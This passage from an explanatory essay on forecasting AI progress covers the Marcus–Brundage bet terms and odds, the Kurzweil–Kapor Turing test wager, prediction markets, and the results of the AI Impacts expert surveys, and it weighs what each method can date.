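The word "reliably" matters as much as "bug-free". Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time on easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades. For 90 percent success, it expects the limit to be tasks that would take a person hours or days. A program of 10,000 lines might take a person several months, so a model could succeed at that task half the time well before it could do so nine times out of ten.

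### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, is much more optimistic. On 30 December that year, Marcus and Brundage published the terms of a bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If p is the probability that Brundage wins, he breaks even when

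2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91 percent. Brundage should therefore accept these terms only if he is at least that confident. They reveal much less about Marcus, who would come out ahead on average even if Brundage had a 90 percent chance of winning. The published terms warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The bet is weaker evidence about Brundage too, because both men promise in a footnote to donate their own amounts whoever wins. The result decides only who chooses the charities. Brundage would control $22,000 if he won and nothing if he lost, compared with his own $20,000 if he had never bet. If he cares about how much money goes where he wants, his break-even point is still 91 percent. But losing would not cost him any extra money, so he had less reason to be careful about the odds.

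The ten tasks include Marcus's earlier tasks on novels and code, but the novels must now be new, and the AI may not read reviews of them. Three other tasks also depend on accurate reading: writing obituaries without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and converting proofs into symbolic form. The proof test suggested in a later clarification uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI must get all 20 right.

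Brundage could lose even if AI did all five of these. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the ten tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans: the proofs, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, the last three with little or no human involvement. If AI is certain to do the other six tasks, Brundage needs two of these four. If the four are independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 70 percent to give him a 91 percent chance of winning. If the proofs are certain as well, he needs one of the remaining three, and about 55 percent each would be enough, which is still very optimistic for the end of 2027.

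A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. It has broad discretion and can deliberate for months, so the verdict may not come until well into 2028. The panel will judge whether each task was technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Nobody needs to have built a system for the task by the deadline. This protects Brundage if companies ignore a task because it has no commercial value, but the panel will then have to estimate what a system could have done.

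### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's own bet has been open since 2002. Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil challenged him. Long Bets, a public register of long-term wagers run by the Long Now Foundation, lists the wager as *Bet 1*. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

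*A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet and leaves the detailed procedures to a committee. Three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with the computer and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the people.

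Gwern notes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the Long Bets register requires even odds. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor therefore shows only that Kurzweil thought he had a better than even chance of winning and that Kapor disagreed. Brundage's terms make sense only if he thought his own chance was much better than even.

Forecasters still disagree about who will win the Turing Test bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor. On Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 people gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 percent in July 2025. In November, two nearly identical markets listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52 and 55 percent.

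The July market pays out on "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so its traders must allow for the possibility that nobody organises the test in time, which may explain part of the gap. Another Metaculus question asked when an AI would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, and the median forecast was May 2029. That implies an only slightly better than even chance of a pass by the end of 2029, which is closer to Manifold's figures.

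Models have already passed shorter tests. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people talked with GPT-4.5 and a human for five minutes and judged the model to be the human 73 percent of the time. A two-hour interview with a judge who knows the usual weaknesses of language models is much harder to pass.

A judge can learn a good deal about how well a machine understands short texts by talking with it. Kapor points out that judges may ask about any subject, so a judge could type in a new story like the one about the wallet and keep asking about it.

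But the test covers very little text. The three judges talk to the computer for six hours in total, which at 40 words a minute is about 14,400 words, or roughly a seventh of a novel. The test also penalises wide reading. A computer that could discuss a Dutch parish history, a Sumerian receipt and the manual for an obsolete telephone exchange would reveal that it was a machine, because no person has read all three. To pass, a machine that had read everything would have to hide most of what it knew. Kurzweil could therefore win with a machine that had read no more than a well-educated person, or lose with one that had read every book but was too polite to pass as human.

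### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 round and the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives the main results of that round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

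In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent answered for four tasks and gave three year-and-probability pairs for each. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

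Several tasks involve reading, translation or programming:

- **Translation.** The system must translate most types of text in most popular languages about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator. In the 2016 round, the median date was 2024. Leading models very probably meet this standard now, but "most popular languages" leaves out thousands of others.
- **A newly discovered language.** The system must match a team of human experts, using a single document in both languages. The Kalamang experiment comes close, but it gave models more material and compared them with only one learner. Nobody appears to have shown that a model can do the full task.
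- **Factual questions.** With access to the Web, the system must answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. Models with a search tool got nearly all of SimpleQA Verified right, so this has probably happened too.
- **Simple Python code.** Given a description of a sorted list and some examples, the system must write clear code to sort one. Models could do this before the 2023 round.
- **A payment website.** The system must build one from scratch from a specification, without further human help. In 2023, respondents gave this at least an even chance by 2028. After the Bun port, it's hard to believe that a leading laboratory couldn't do it already.

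In the 2023 round, all five tasks had at least an even chance by 2033. Dates for individual tasks have moved in both directions between rounds. From 2022 to 2023, they moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys, with an average shift of one year earlier across all 32. But of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. Part of the reason may be that respondents estimate how many years remain, so they can't give a date in the past. They still gave a future date for writing a sorting program after models had learned to do it.

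The surveys also ask about human-level performance as a whole, in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when the same is true of every occupation. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50 percent:

| Round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
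| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for machines doing every occupation are between 56 and 104 years later than the dates for every task, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The questions about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, while the questions about occupations did not. Before answering about all occupations, people also gave dates for particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular job may make its difficult parts easier to notice.

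Even a smaller change in wording had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, and did the same for two other probabilities. The other half estimated the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, answers to the first version put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, while answers to the second put it 34 years away, in 2057.

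An average date also doesn't show how far people disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent.

According to the same review, surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues compared people who replied with people who did not, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This eases the concern about who replied, but it can't show whether optimists are more likely to become AI researchers in the first place.

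According to Portfolio, only 10 percent of those invited to the newest round replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared and predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

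None of these dates would settle Kurzweil's forecast. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to outperform human workers, none of whom has read every book, so a machine could reach that standard without reading most of the books in the world's libraries.

### What each method can date

Kurzweil extrapolated from hardware trends, which can predict when a given amount of computing power will be available but not what machines will do with it. Epoch reached its range of 2026 to 2032 by extrapolating from data trends. This comes closer to predicting when machines will read all human writing, but it doesn't cover when they will understand or remember it.

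Forecasters can also extrapolate test scores, but a steady trend in the average doesn't show when models will gain a particular ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved suddenly when people prompted them to work step by step. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted too late a date. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

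Expert surveys can ask for a date for anything that can be described in a question, including abilities with no trend to extrapolate. But two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce dates half a century apart, so surveys are probably more useful for showing how expectations change when the wording stays the same. When asked the same question, researchers brought the date for every task forward by 18 years between 2022 and the end of 2024.

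Bets and most markets are about whether something will happen by a fixed deadline. A forecaster can estimate a date from several markets with different deadlines, or from a question about the date itself, like the one on Metaculus. The main advantage of bets and markets is that somebody has to write down what counts as the event happening. But changes that make a question easier to judge can also make the conditions for a "yes" easier to meet, as happened with Marcus's prediction about code. A bet also reflects only two people's views, and a public figure may accept poor odds to make a point.

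No survey, bet or market appears to cover when machines will read, understand and remember all human writing and code. The existing questions cover small parts of that task, such as one new novel, one program or a few hours of conversation. They barely test memory, because the novel market supplies the whole book and the survey's factual questions allow a web search.

Multiplying the odds for novels and code would not give the odds that a machine will read, understand and remember all human writing and code. The two abilities are not independent, and a model that can answer questions about any novel it is given may never have processed most of the others. A closed-book exam on randomly chosen library books would be specific enough for a market, if someone agreed to write and judge it.
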